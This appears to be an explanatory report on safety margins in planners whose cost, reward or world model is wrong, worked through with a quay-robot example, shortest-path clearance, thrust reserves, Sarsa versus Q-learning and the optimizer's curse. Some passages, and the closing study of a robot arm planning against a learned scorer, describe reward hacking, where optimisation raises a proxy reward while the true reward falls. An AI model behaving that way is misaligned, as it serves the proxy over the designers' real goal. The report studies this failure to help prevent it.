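# Safety margins in planning agents whose cost, reward or world model is wrong

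## What is a safety margin, and what can be wrong in a planner?

A planning agent, or planner, searches over possible sequences of actions and picks the one that its world model and cost function rate best. Warehouse robots, automated cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems all contain planners. The safety margin of a plan is how much can go wrong before the plan fails. When the cost is time or distance, the lowest-cost plan often passes close to obstacles, so a small mistake in the model or the cost is enough to cause an accident. Researchers in robotics and control theory have long studied wrong models. Research on misspecified rewards is newer and developed largely separately, although the resulting accidents can look identical.

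### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel along a canal. The short route is 40 metres long and follows the edge of the quay, 30 centimetres from the drop. The long route is 70 metres long, goes through a courtyard and never comes within three metres of the water. At one metre per second, the short route takes 40 seconds and the long route takes 70.

To compare them, the planner needs a description of the present situation, called the state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the smallest set of variables that, together with the future control inputs, determines what happens next. The designer decides what to leave out. Position, heading and speed may be enough for a car in city traffic, but a racing car's state also needs to describe its tyres and suspension. If the quay robot's state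 has no variable for wet stone, its planner has to treat wet and dry days alike.

The actions are the available steering and speed commands. The world model predicts what follows each of them. The cost function scores the result, here adding one unit per second and a penalty of, say, 2,000 units for falling in. Constraints are limits that a plan may not break however much time it would save, such as "stay at least 20 centimetres from the edge". The search generates candidate plans, runs each through the world model, discards those that break a constraint and adds up the cost of the rest.

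Suppose the model gives a fall a 0.1 per cent chance on the quay and no chance in the courtyard. The quay then costs 40 + 0.001 × 2,000 = 42 and the courtyard costs 70, so the robot takes the quay. With these costs, the quay is the right choice until the chance of a fall there reaches 1.5 per cent, when both routes cost 70.

The motors then carry out the first stretch of the plan, the sensors measure where the robot ended up, and the planner searches again from there. The parts of this loop run at different speeds. In the textbook's example of a quadrotor drone, the three-dimensional map updates about twice a second, the trajectory planner runs about ten times a second and the flight controller about two hundred times, so five plans in a row may rest on the same map. Replanning corrects many small errors, but only those that show up early enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and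 colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works on the safety of learned world models, points out that replanning offers no protection once the delays in sensing, computing and acting exceed the time left to intervene.

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward for each step, and a discount factor that sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one:

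M = (S, A, P, R, g)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including states the robot was never supposed to reach. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, with later steps discounted:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + g·R(s₁, a₁) + g²·R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

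Here E is the average over all chance outcomes when the policy π chooses the actions. The averaging matters for safety because it is why the sum above counted a ruined robot as only two extra seconds.

One exercise in the textbook has the same elements. A drone crosses a 20-by-20 grid with a storm in it. Each step spent away from the goal costs 1, and a drone that has not arrived after 100 steps crashes, at a cost of 100. The storm pushes the drone in a random direction, with a probability that falls with distance from the storm's centre. At the drone's starting corner, that probability is about 30 per cent. Halving the assumed width of the storm reduces it to less than 1 per cent. Students compute a policy that is exactly optimal for the assumed storm and costs, but may not be for others. Gammelli and colleagues note that the method, dynamic programming, needs an accurate model of the dynamics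 and a known cost function, and that friction and contact make such a model hard to get in robotics.

### Ways of measuring a margin

Clearance, the smallest distance between a path and any hazard, is the most common margin in path planning. Shavit (2026), in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, considers a car entering a parking bay where it can stand with half a metre free around it. If the driver may switch between forward and reverse only once, backing in can keep at least 0.44 metres of clearance all the way, while driving in nose first can keep no more than about 0.17. The car ends up with the same half metre around it either way, so its final position doesn't show how close it came to a hazard on the way in.

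Clearance also ignores speed. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a paper on a set of safety rules for automated cars, gives this as the reason for considering other measures. A car ten metres behind a lorry would hit it in ten seconds at a closing speed of one metre per second, but in half a second at twenty. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, measures this difference. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold for a critical encounter.

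But the robot on the quay drives parallel to the edge, so it is not on a collision course and has no time to collision, even though a 30-centimetre swerve would put it in the canal. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) reports the same problem from a test track, where time to collision could not be calculated when the vehicle and pedestrian were not on course to collide. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a study of controllers for automated driving, therefore reports two margins, time to collision with the car ahead and distance to the lane edge. It leaves out the time to collision for every run in which the vehicle left its lane, because such a vehicle no longer has the other car in front of it and might otherwise have scored well after driving off the road.

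Whether the robot can stop depends on its brakes as well as its distance and time from the edge. Suppose it is 80 centimetres from the edge of the quay and heading straight for it at one metre per second. The time to collision is 0.8 seconds whether the stone is wet or dry. If the brakes can slow the robot at two metres per second squared on dry stone, it needs 25 centimetres to stop. If they manage only half a metre per second squared on wet stone, it needs a full metre. Salah and colleagues describe a measure that accounts for this difference, the proportion of stopping distance, which is the distance available divided by the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop. It is 3.2 on the dry quay and 0.8 on the wet one, and a value below 1 means that braking can no longer prevent the collision. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*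 (2024) traces each recorded collision back to the point after which no evasive manoeuvre would have helped, then checks whether a safety measure indicated danger before that point and by how much.

A margin can also be a probability. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025), on collision avoidance for aircraft, lists both the minimum separation between two aircraft and the probability that they come within a set unsafe distance. These two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. Suppose the unsafe distance is 10 metres. System A keeps 30 metres in 99 flights out of 100 and 5 metres in the remaining one, while system B keeps 15 metres every time. A's average separation is nearly twice B's, but only A has near collisions. Counting near misses does not give the chance of a crash. To estimate that, statisticians have to fit a distribution to the extreme end of the measured values and extrapolate to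 the point of contact, as Salah and colleagues explain.

Slack is the distance between a plan and a limit. If the rule is to stay 20 centimetres from the water, the quay route has 10 centimetres of slack. A plan that touches the limit has none, and engineers then call the constraint active. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* proposes a similar safety score, which measures how far a vehicle is within the inequalities in the rules and is negative when it violates them. Such a score is only as good as the rule. A plan with no slack under a two-metre limit is further from the water than the quay route, which has 10 centimetres of slack under a 20-centimetre limit.

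Tolerated model error, the measure closest to this report's subject, is how wrong the world model can be before the plan fails. Over 40 metres of quay, a steady, uncorrected steering bias of 0.43 degrees uses up the 30 centimetres of clearance. If the exposed stretch were only 4 metres long, the same clearance would absorb a bias of 4.3 degrees. Sensor feedback would raise both tolerated biases considerably, by an amount that depends on how quickly the robot notices it is drifting. Tolerated model error is also the hardest margin to calculate, because somebody has to decide which errors to consider.

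### Where the error enters

Every ingredient of the quay example can be wrong.

The cost or reward is the obvious place to start. Designers want something, the true reward, and give the planner a written or learned stand-in for it, the proxy reward. A difference between them that changes which plans come out ahead is reward misspecification. Pricing the fall at 200 seconds instead of 2,000 would be an example. (When optimisation drives the proxy up and the true reward down, researchers speak of reward hacking.)

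The list of hazards and constraints can have gaps. The quay robot's designers may have penalized its own fall but forgotten the cyclist who has to swerve around it. Wang and colleagues mention that a cost which counts only collisions may omit excessive force, spills, dropped objects and coming too close to people. The form of a limit also matters. A budget for average cost allows a few terrible runs among many clean ones, while a chance constraint caps the probability of failure. A rule that applies to every run allows no failures, so a planner can stay within the average budget and still break this rule.

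The world model may also be wrong about what an action leads to, such as how far the robot slides on wet stone. Good average accuracy is only weak evidence that the planner will perform well. The survey cites experiments in which more accurate one-step predictions did not reliably give a better controller, because a model can predict most outcomes well and still rank two candidate actions in the wrong order.

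An error in the estimate of the present state can spoil a plan even when the model and the cost are right. On the quay, a position error of 40 centimetres is larger than the whole clearance. Sometimes the sensor reading arrives late, or the reading is good but the system doesn't remember it. For example, a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van may drop out of the internal state, and the model then correctly predicts what would happen if the pedestrian weren't there.

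The last part that can be wrong is the search. If it only proposes routes along the waterfront, ranking those routes perfectly does not help. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring how often the candidates include a manoeuvre already known to be safe. A thorough search can also cause errors, by finding the plans that the model overrates.

Even when a planner chooses well, execution can fail because a command arrives late or a motor reaches its limit. The survey includes such failures in a scheme of six stages: data and observations, state and memory, prediction, evaluation and planning, control, and feedback and updating. It assigns blame to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong and treats the rest as propagation. If nobody ever collected data on wet stone, the fault lies in the data, even though it shows up as a bad prediction, then a bad ranking, then a fall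 into the water. This rule is a convention, and the survey does not claim that every accident has one identifiable cause. The rule is still useful because it keeps an investigator from counting the same error more than once.

Many errors make no difference. If the true chance of a fall on the quay is 1 per cent, the model's figure of 0.1 per cent is wrong by a factor of ten, but the quay costs 60 and is still the better route. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical when it changes something that affects safety, such as which plans are feasible, how the safest ones rank, which action the planner selects, or the smallest margin it predicts.

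### The same fall from different causes

Now suppose the robot does fall in, and that the true chance of a fall on that route was 5 per cent. The true price is 2,000 seconds. With both figures right, the planner would have gone through the courtyard. Several different mistakes send it along the quay:

| What the planner works with | Chance of a fall | Price of a fall (seconds) | Cost of quay | Cost of courtyard | Choice |
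|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | 5% | 2,000 | 140 | 70 | Courtyard |
| World model underrates the chance | 0.1% | 2,000 | 42 | 70 | Quay |
| Designers price the fall too low | 5% | 200 | 50 | 70 | Quay |
| Designers leave the fall out | 5% | 0 | 40 | 70 | Quay |
| Model still wrong, price raised tenfold | 0.1% | 20,000 | 60 | 70 | Quay |

Wang and colleagues distinguish specification errors, where a hazard is missing from the reward, cost or constraints, from cases where the hazard is included but looks small because the predicted state or cost is wrong. A planner with a specification error can still make perfect predictions. For example, the planner in the fourth row forecasts the danger exactly but gives it zero weight.

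That is why a remedy for one fault may not fix another. More driving data from wet days would fix the fault in the second row but not the one in the fourth, where somebody has to think of the hazard and write it down. Raising the penalty seems like the natural response to an accident, and it would fix the fault in the third row. With the wrong model, though, even a penalty ten times as large would fail, because it would have to pass 30,000 before the planner switched routes. If the model put the chance of a fall at zero, no penalty would be high enough. Caution about uncertain predictions can make the robot keep farther away from a danger on its list, but it doesn't help with dangers that aren't listed.

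The wreck in the canal fits every row but the first. To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs records from before the fall of the sensor readings, the inferred state, the predictions for each candidate, the choice and what the motors did. The investigator can then run the choice again with the true consequences in place of the predicted ones. If the planner now goes through the courtyard, the prediction or the state estimate was at fault. If it still takes the quay, the fault is in the cost, the hazard list or the search. Few published studies allow this. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers working on real systems often observe the behaviour without the intermediate records needed to tell a modelling error from one of specification, timing or control.

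The distinction is also less clear when a single neural network learns to predict both the motion and its cost, as in many current world models. If a fall is assigned too low a cost, the error may then be in what the network learned and not in what the designers specified. Engineers can't tell whether to repair the motion prediction or the cost prediction unless the logs store the two separately.

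## Why does minimising time or distance leave so little clearance?

The quay example was designed so that the short route ran beside the water, but planners also produce such routes in problems that weren't designed that way. An obstacle changes a distance-minimising planner's route only when it blocks the straight line to the goal, and the shortest way round it runs right along its surface.

### Shortest paths bend at corners

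For a point-sized robot moving among polygonal obstacles, a shortest path consists of straight lines that bend only at obstacle corners, so its clearance at every bend is zero. If a path bends in open space or against a flat wall, a small enough straight cut across the bend shortens it without hitting anything, so the original path wasn't the shortest. The cut fails only at a corner that juts into the free space, where the obstacle blocks it. Real robots have width, but planners usually allow for it by enlarging each obstacle by the robot's radius. Zero clearance from the enlarged obstacle means that the side of the robot scrapes the real corner.

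In two dimensions, the shortest path around an obstacle touches its corners. *Shortest-Path Roadmaps* (LaValle, 2020) describes a method based on this fact that may be the oldest motion-planning algorithm. It connects every pair of corners that a straight line can graze without entering an obstacle, adds the start and the goal, and searches the resulting network for the shortest route. LaValle notes that seeking the shortest route conflicts directly with maximising clearance. If the robot may not touch an obstacle, there is no shortest path, because moving any path a little closer to the corner makes it shorter. The algorithm therefore has to allow contact, and someone must then move the finished path off the corners. They can move it as little as they like, and minimising distance gives them no reason to move it further. *Euclidean shortest paths* (LaValle, 2020) explains that in three dimensions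 the path can bend anywhere along an obstacle's edge and exact solutions are much harder to compute, but the path still touches the obstacles it goes round.

Robots in the field have the same problem. D\* and related planners find the lowest-cost path across a grid and repair it as the map changes. Karlsson, Koval and colleagues (2021), in *D+*, observe that such planners keep close to the inside of every bend, which leaves no room for errors in the map, in the robot's estimate of its position or in how well it follows the path. A common remedy is to inflate the obstacles by a fixed amount, but this can close a narrow passage that the robot could have used. Karlsson and colleagues instead add a cost to grid cells near an obstacle. The added cost falls as 1/(d + 1), where d is the distance from the obstacle in cells, and is zero beyond a set range. The path stays outside that range where there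 is room, and runs down the middle of a narrow tunnel.

Karlsson and colleagues tried this on a four-legged robot, which visited seven waypoints over about 335 metres of tunnel without a collision, and on a drone in a cave. The drone had a separate reflex that pushed it away from nearby obstacles, and this triggered four times. In the most serious case, the planner had gone fairly tightly round an obstacle, and the software that followed the path looked too far ahead and cut the corner. Because a path follower can use up clearance that the planner left, they suggest widening the band around obstacles that the planner penalises.

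### The price of a metre

Clearance is often cheap. Suppose the start and the goal lie 10 metres either side of the centre of a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre, and the planner has to stay outside a circle of radius R around the same centre. The shortest path runs straight to the circle, follows it round and leaves in a straight line. Each straight part is √(100 − R²) metres long and the arc spans an angle of 2·arcsin(R/10), so the total length is

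L(R) = 2·√(100 − R²) + 2R·arcsin(R/10)

Two terms cancel in the derivative, which leaves

L′(R) = 2·arcsin(R/10)

With R = 1, the path touches the pillar and is 20.10 metres long. With R = 1.5, it clears the pillar by half a metre and is 20.23 metres long, about 0.6 per cent longer. Most people would readily accept the extra 0.13 metres for that clearance, but a planner that minimises only distance takes the shorter path.

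The derivative is the extra path length per metre of added clearance. At the pillar's surface it is 0.2 metres per metre, so the first 10 centimetres of clearance add about 2 centimetres to the path. At one metre of clearance, it is twice as large.

Mathematicians call such a price a Lagrange multiplier. As Boyd and Vandenberghe explain in *Convex Optimization*, the multiplier of a limit is the rate at which the best achievable cost rises as the limit tightens. For a planner that minimises time, it is the time saved per unit of margin given up. At the optimum, the multiplier times the slack is zero:

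multiplier × slack = 0

Complementary slackness means that if giving up clearance would save any time, the constraint is active and the best plan keeps no more clearance than required. Extra clearance remains only where giving it up would save no time, for example on an open stretch with no obstacle near the best line. If the designer requires half a metre, the planner keeps exactly half a metre at the tightest point, and a map error of 60 centimetres can still cause a collision.

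Boyd and Vandenberghe's theory is simplest for convex problems, where any locally best solution is also the best overall. Going round a pillar is not convex, because the robot can pass on the left or the right, but under mild conditions the rule holds for the best path on either side. In convex problems, the multiplier also gives a lower bound on the time or distance that a larger margin adds. The pillar example fits this pattern, since the multiplier at the pillar's surface predicts 0.10 metres of extra path for half a metre of clearance, and the true figure is 0.125 metres.

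Keeping clearance adds much more time in drone racing. In *Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (2026), a planner that aimed for fixed waypoints produced a lap of 4.14 seconds. A planner that could use the whole opening of each gate passed as close as possible to the inner edges and cut the lap by 7.2 per cent, to 3.84 seconds. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) reports that its controller also cut corners when its cost function counted little besides time. This risked hitting the gates, so the paper adds a penalty for straying from the centre line that grows as the drone approaches each gate.

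Limits on average risk also leave no slack. In a constrained MDP, the planner maximises reward while keeping a second running total, the safety cost, within a budget on average. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if no policy with the highest unrestricted reward fits within the budget, every optimal policy that does fit uses all of it. If a permitted policy left some budget unused, mixing in a small share of a policy with the highest unrestricted reward would raise the reward and still keep the average cost within budget, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

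If a budget of one fall per hundred trips replaces the penalty, and the chance of a fall on the quay is still 5 per cent, the fastest policy that meets the budget takes the 40-second quay route on one trip in five, chosen at random, and the 70-second courtyard route on the rest. Its trips average 64 seconds. Always taking the courtyard route would also meet the budget, but it would be slower. If the true chance of a fall turns out to be 10 per cent, the robot falls in twice per hundred trips on average, because the policy was planned to use the whole budget at 5 per cent.

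The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it carries over to a neural network only if the network can represent the best permitted policy. Fan and colleagues also built a training method on the theorem. When a policy is safer than the budget requires, the method raises the policy's cost towards the limit. That makes sense if the cost estimate is right and the budget is the risk someone actually intends to accept. If the designers chose the budget with some unstated slack in mind, the method removes that slack.

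Engineers who run industrial processes treat this lack of clearance as a routine design problem. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* starts from the observation that a plant usually runs most economically as close as possible to its active constraints. Disturbances would then push it past them, so engineers keep the plant away from the constraints by a distance called the back-off, and look for the control design that keeps the resulting loss of money smallest.

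### Full power leaves nothing for corrections

A plan can also have no margin, even far from any obstacle, if it uses all the force the motors or brakes can deliver. Suppose a car has to cover 100 metres from rest and stop at a line, and can accelerate or brake at up to 2 metres per second squared. The fastest plan accelerates fully for 50 metres and brakes fully for the other 50, which takes 14.1 seconds. Control theorists call this pattern bang-bang, because the command jumps from one limit to the other. If the brakes are 5 per cent weaker than modelled, the car overshoots the line by 2.6 metres. Replanning while braking doesn't help, since the brakes are already fully on.

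If the planner assumes braking of only 1.8 metres per second squared, the trip takes 14.5 seconds, about 3 per cent longer, and the car can stop at the line even with the weaker brakes.

Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*, made the same trade with a racing drone. Time was the only term in their cost function. They note that the true optimum is almost always at the limits of the motors and leaves no control authority, meaning no spare thrust with which to correct an error, so even a small disturbance could put the rest of the trajectory out of reach. Their drone could produce thrust of about four times its own weight, and they planned laps for several lower ratios:

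| Thrust-to-weight ratio in the plan | Thrust held in reserve | Planned lap time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 10% | 5.81 s |
| 3.3 | 18% | 6.10 s |
| 3.15 | 21% | 6.27 s |
| 2.5 | 38% | 7.14 s |

Keeping thrust in reserve also makes the laps slower. Lowering the planned thrust-to-weight ratio adds about 1 second per unit between 3.6 and 3.3, and about 1.3 seconds per unit between 3.15 and 2.5. Foehn and colleagues flew the laps planned at 3.3 and 3.15, and both were faster than the best laps of two professional pilots whose drones had the same thrust limit.

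Foehn and colleagues needed the reserve thrust because the drone typically flew about 0.7 metres from its planned position, more than twice the 0.3-metre tolerance that the planner had used for passing a waypoint. They attribute these errors to uncorrected delays, a flight controller tuned for human pilots, and a drag model that earlier work had checked only up to 5 metres per second. The reserve didn't prevent the errors, but it gave the controller thrust to correct them.

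Later drone teams keep some thrust in reserve for similar reasons. *Efficient and Robust Time-Optimal Trajectory Planning and Control for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (2023) warns that model errors and outside disturbances can make a drone flying at its motion limits lose its trajectory altogether. *On Your Own* (2025) uses a conservative thrust-to-weight ratio of 3.8 in its trajectory generator to cover modelling errors.

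Protecting clearance doesn't by itself protect this reserve of thrust. The planner in *Drone Navigation for Fast, Safe Emergency Response* (2026) keeps every planned trajectory inside obstacle-free corridors, but the trajectories still resemble bang-bang ones. The guarantee covers only the plan, and a gust may push the drone towards the edge of a corridor when the motors have little thrust left to resist it.

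### A robot arm and two unseen pillars

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) measured how much clearance a learned policy keeps and what happens when an obstacle grows. A simulated robot arm had to move its hand to a goal past two upright pillars, each with a radius of 30 millimetres. At least one pillar always blocked the straight line to the goal. The policy received the hand's position and velocity and the goal's position, but nothing about the pillars. It could still learn roughly where they stood, because they drifted by no more than 15 millimetres around fixed positions. The arm does not plan at run time, since it follows a policy learned in advance, but training pushes that policy towards the highest reward, so the same reasoning about optima applies.

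The reward favoured getting closer to the goal and reaching it. It subtracted 0.05 for every step and a further 0.2 for every step the hand spent inside a pillar. (The simulated pillars were not solid, so the hand could pass through them.) Outside a pillar there was no collision penalty, whether the hand passed one millimetre away or ten centimetres away. Because every step reduced the reward, the best collision-free path skimmed the pillar's surface.

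Hao then added a charge for proximity, adapted from artificial potential fields, an older planning method in which obstacles repel the robot. For a clearance of d millimetres, with d between 0 and 80, the charge per step is

1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

The proximity penalty is 1.5 at a pillar's surface, 0.375 at 40 millimetres and zero from 80 millimetres outwards. A further penalty for rising above the pillars never applied. Over 30 training runs with each reward, the hand's closest approach to a pillar averaged 47.9 millimetres with the proximity penalty and 9.6 millimetres without it.

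Hao tested the trained policies on thicker pillars. The table gives the share of attempts in which the hand reached the goal without touching a pillar. It includes two rewards with a much larger collision penalty, and Hao did ten training runs with each of these.

| Reward | Clearance in training conditions | Success, 30 mm pillars | Success, 40 mm | Success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision charge 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
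| Collision charge 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Collision charge 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Collision charge 0.2 plus proximity charge | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

With pillars of the original size, the policies with and without the proximity charge succeeded about equally often, and the difference was well within chance. When the pillars grew by 5 millimetres, success without the proximity charge fell to 69.3 per cent. That policy had almost no margin, which could not be seen from success rates under training conditions alone.

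Neither policy reacted to the thicker pillars, because neither could perceive them. The hand followed the same path, so each extra millimetre of pillar reduced the clearance by a millimetre. The policy with the proximity penalty still had an average clearance of 22.9 millimetres at the largest pillar size, but 5.3 per cent of its attempts now ended in a collision. Hao compared these results with those of a conventional planner that was given the pillars' size and position. The planner kept about 49 millimetres of clearance at every size and never collided, but its paths were more than twice as long.

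The margin made the learned path about 19 per cent longer, at 0.57 metres instead of 0.48. That increase is far larger than the 0.6 per cent in the round-pillar example, partly because the clearance here is wider than the pillar's radius and the whole trip is only half a metre. The policy also failed to reach some goals at the far edge of the workspace, and Hao did not establish why.

Making the collision penalty 25 times as large left the clearance unchanged. At 50 times, the average clearance rose to 17.3 millimetres, but the gain was uneven. Only two of the ten policies still succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 trained with the proximity penalty. Once a path no longer touches the pillar, the collision penalty is zero whatever its rate, so raising the rate doesn't push the path further out. The small increase probably came from the drifting pillars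 and from the random actions that the policy tries during training, both of which can turn a near miss into a collision. Hao tested no penalty above 10 and doesn't rule out that a larger one would work.

With no proximity penalty in the reward, the policy still collided in 83.1 per cent of attempts with the thickest pillars when Hao gave it the pillars' size and position, so a lack of information about the pillars does not explain the result. Two other learning algorithms left similarly thin clearances of about 8 millimetres. Halving the weight of the proximity penalty cut the clearance to 25 millimetres. Doubling the weight raised the clearance to 68 millimetres, but the policy then never learned to reach the goal in three runs out of ten.

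These results all come from one simulated task. The hand can pass through the pillars, so collisions have unusually small consequences, which Hao acknowledges is part of the reason for the steep decline. Hao also kept the pillars at one size throughout training. Training with pillars of several sizes would have favoured keeping a distance from them even under a plain collision penalty.

### Planners that count their own slips

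An example in the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook isolates the effect of uncertainty. A walker moves on a grid with a start and a goal in the bottom corners and a cliff along the bottom edge between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the walker back to the start. While learning, the walker usually takes the action it currently rates best, but one time in ten it picks a direction at random.

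Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods that differ in one term. Both keep an estimate Q of the total reward that follows from each action in each cell, and both correct it after every step. They move the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the value of the next cell:

Q-learning: reward + value of the best action in the next cell

Sarsa: reward + value of the action actually taken in the next cell

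Q-learning therefore rates a cell as if the walker would take no more random steps. It learns the shortest path, along the cliff edge, and the random steps sometimes send the walker over. Sarsa's estimates include the random steps, so cells beside the cliff get low values and the walker learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Sarsa collects more reward during learning, even though Q-learning's path is better for a walker that takes no random steps.

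In the usual version of the grid, the cliff is ten cells long. A random step goes towards it one time in four, so the chance of falling is 2.5 per cent in each cell along the edge and about 22 per cent over the whole crossing. Each fall loses 100 points, so the average loss is roughly 22 points, whereas walking along the top row takes only four extra steps. Another textbook section, *On-Policy Learning*, gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the best route can be dangerous if the robot still takes exploratory steps.

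Both methods face the same cliff and the same reward, which includes no bonus for clearance. Sarsa learns a path farther from the edge because its value estimates include the effects of its own random steps, some of which lead off the cliff. A larger penalty for falling would not move Q-learning's final path away from the edge, because Q-learning's estimate for that path assumes no falls. Sutton and Barto add that if the share of random steps shrank gradually to zero, both methods would end up on the path along the edge, which is the best path for an agent that never takes a random step.

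Minimising time or distance therefore produces a thin margin when the planner is overconfident. In the round pillar example, a collision might carry a penalty of 2,000 seconds, the same as a fall on the quay. At one metre per second, half a metre of clearance adds an eighth of a second, so it is worth having if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 1 in 16,000. A planner that assumes it will follow its path exactly puts that chance at zero with or without the clearance, so it skims the pillar. A planner that allows for errors chooses differently, but only in response to the errors it includes. Sarsa's detour allows for the random steps that occurred during learning, and it would protect against a cliff edge that later crumbles only by luck.

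## Why does a harder search favour plans that are overrated?

A planner that accounts for the risk of a fall can still choose a dangerous route, even if its risk estimates are right on average. In the canal example, where the true chance of a fall is 5 per cent, the waterside route has a cost of 140 and the courtyard route 70. The planner's estimates of that chance are normally distributed around the true value, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The waterside route appears to have the lower cost only if the estimate is below 1.5 per cent, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. If the search proposes 20 equally dangerous waterside routes with independent errors, the chance that at least one appears to have a lower cost than the courtyard route rises to 56 per cent, and with 100 routes it is 98 per cent.

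A planner that searches for the lowest-cost route tends to choose the one whose danger it underestimates most, because underestimating a hazard makes the route through it appear to have a lower cost. Overestimating danger does less harm, because the robot only avoids a safe route and takes a detour.

### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every single estimate is unbiased. Take three options that are all truly worth zero, with independent, normally distributed estimates whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is zero on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85. (Smith and Winkler corrected one of the paper's figures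 in 2007. The 0.85 doesn't depend on it, since it equals 3/(2√π).)

The disappointment grows with the number of plans N. Let all N plans have the same true value and let their errors be normal with standard deviation s. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all N errors, and each term of that sum averages exp(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms gives

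expected largest error ≤ (ln N)/t + t·s²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, which leaves

expected largest error ≤ s·√(2 ln N)

With N = 256 plans, the bound is 3.33 standard deviations, and the actual figure for independent errors is about 2.8. Squaring the number of plans to 65,536 raises the bound only to 4.71.

Only errors that differ between plans cause this effect. If the model underestimates every route by ten seconds, the ranking stays the same, so the planner makes the same choice. A shared error can still do harm when the planner compares a score with a fixed value, such as a maximum permitted risk.

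Disappointment also doesn't mean that the search made things worse. If the plans' true values are normally distributed too, and the errors are independent and equally large for every plan, a larger search still finds better plans on average, although it exaggerates how good they are. The trouble starts when the errors are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a planner compares ordinary plans, which are worth 0 and have errors with a standard deviation of 1, with unfamiliar plans, which are worth −3 and have errors with a standard deviation of 3:

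| Plans of each kind | Average highest estimate, ordinary plans | Average highest estimate, unfamiliar plans |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −1.31 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.52 |

The planner usually picks an ordinary plan when it has two of each kind to choose from, but with a hundred of each it usually picks an unfamiliar one and loses 3. The same problem arises with learned models, because they predict well near their training data and worse away from it.

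*SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a planner for automated driving, proves a version of the curse for planners. If the model is unbiased for each plan, the planner on average overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as that plan falls short of the best one available. In any single case, the shortfall is at most the error on the chosen plan minus the error on the best plan. The planner therefore loses nothing if the model is right about those two plans, however wrong it is about the others.

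### A robot arm that stopped opening drawers

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how harder search affects the true reward. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.) The experiments used two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window.

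The planner's reward came from a scorer, a small neural network trained on comparisons between pairs of short clips. For the walkers, crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs per robot, and their answers matched the true ranking on 73 per cent of the HalfCheetah pairs and 64 per cent of the Hopper pairs. For the arm, a deliberately noisy program supplied up to 2,000 comparisons per task and was right on 86 to 88 per cent of them. Bakshi and Bose also compared several hundred pairs themselves without knowing the true ranking. They called 13 to 18 per cent of the pairs ties and were right on more than 97 per cent of the rest.

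The planner uses a method called model predictive path integral control, or MPPI. At every step it takes the plan of a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour, and makes 256 noisy copies of it, each 20 steps long. It runs every copy through the simulator, adds up the scorer's rewards and gives the copy a weight proportional to

exp(score/λ)

The planner then executes the first action of the weighted average and starts again. The temperature λ sets the search strength. At λ = 3, many copies contribute, while at λ = 0.01 nearly all the weight goes to the copy with the highest score. Because the planner used the true simulator as its world model, any loss relative to a planner with the true reward came from the scorer.

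The table gives the average true return, meaning the total true reward over an episode:

| Planner | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, learned scorer | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
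| Hard search, learned scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

With the learned scorers, hard search did worse than gentle search in every column, and worse than using no planner. With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, and the return was 76 per cent below that of the cloned policy, which opened the drawer in all ten of its runs. With the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy everywhere except on Hopper, where the planner looked 20 steps ahead and the robot usually fell over later than that.

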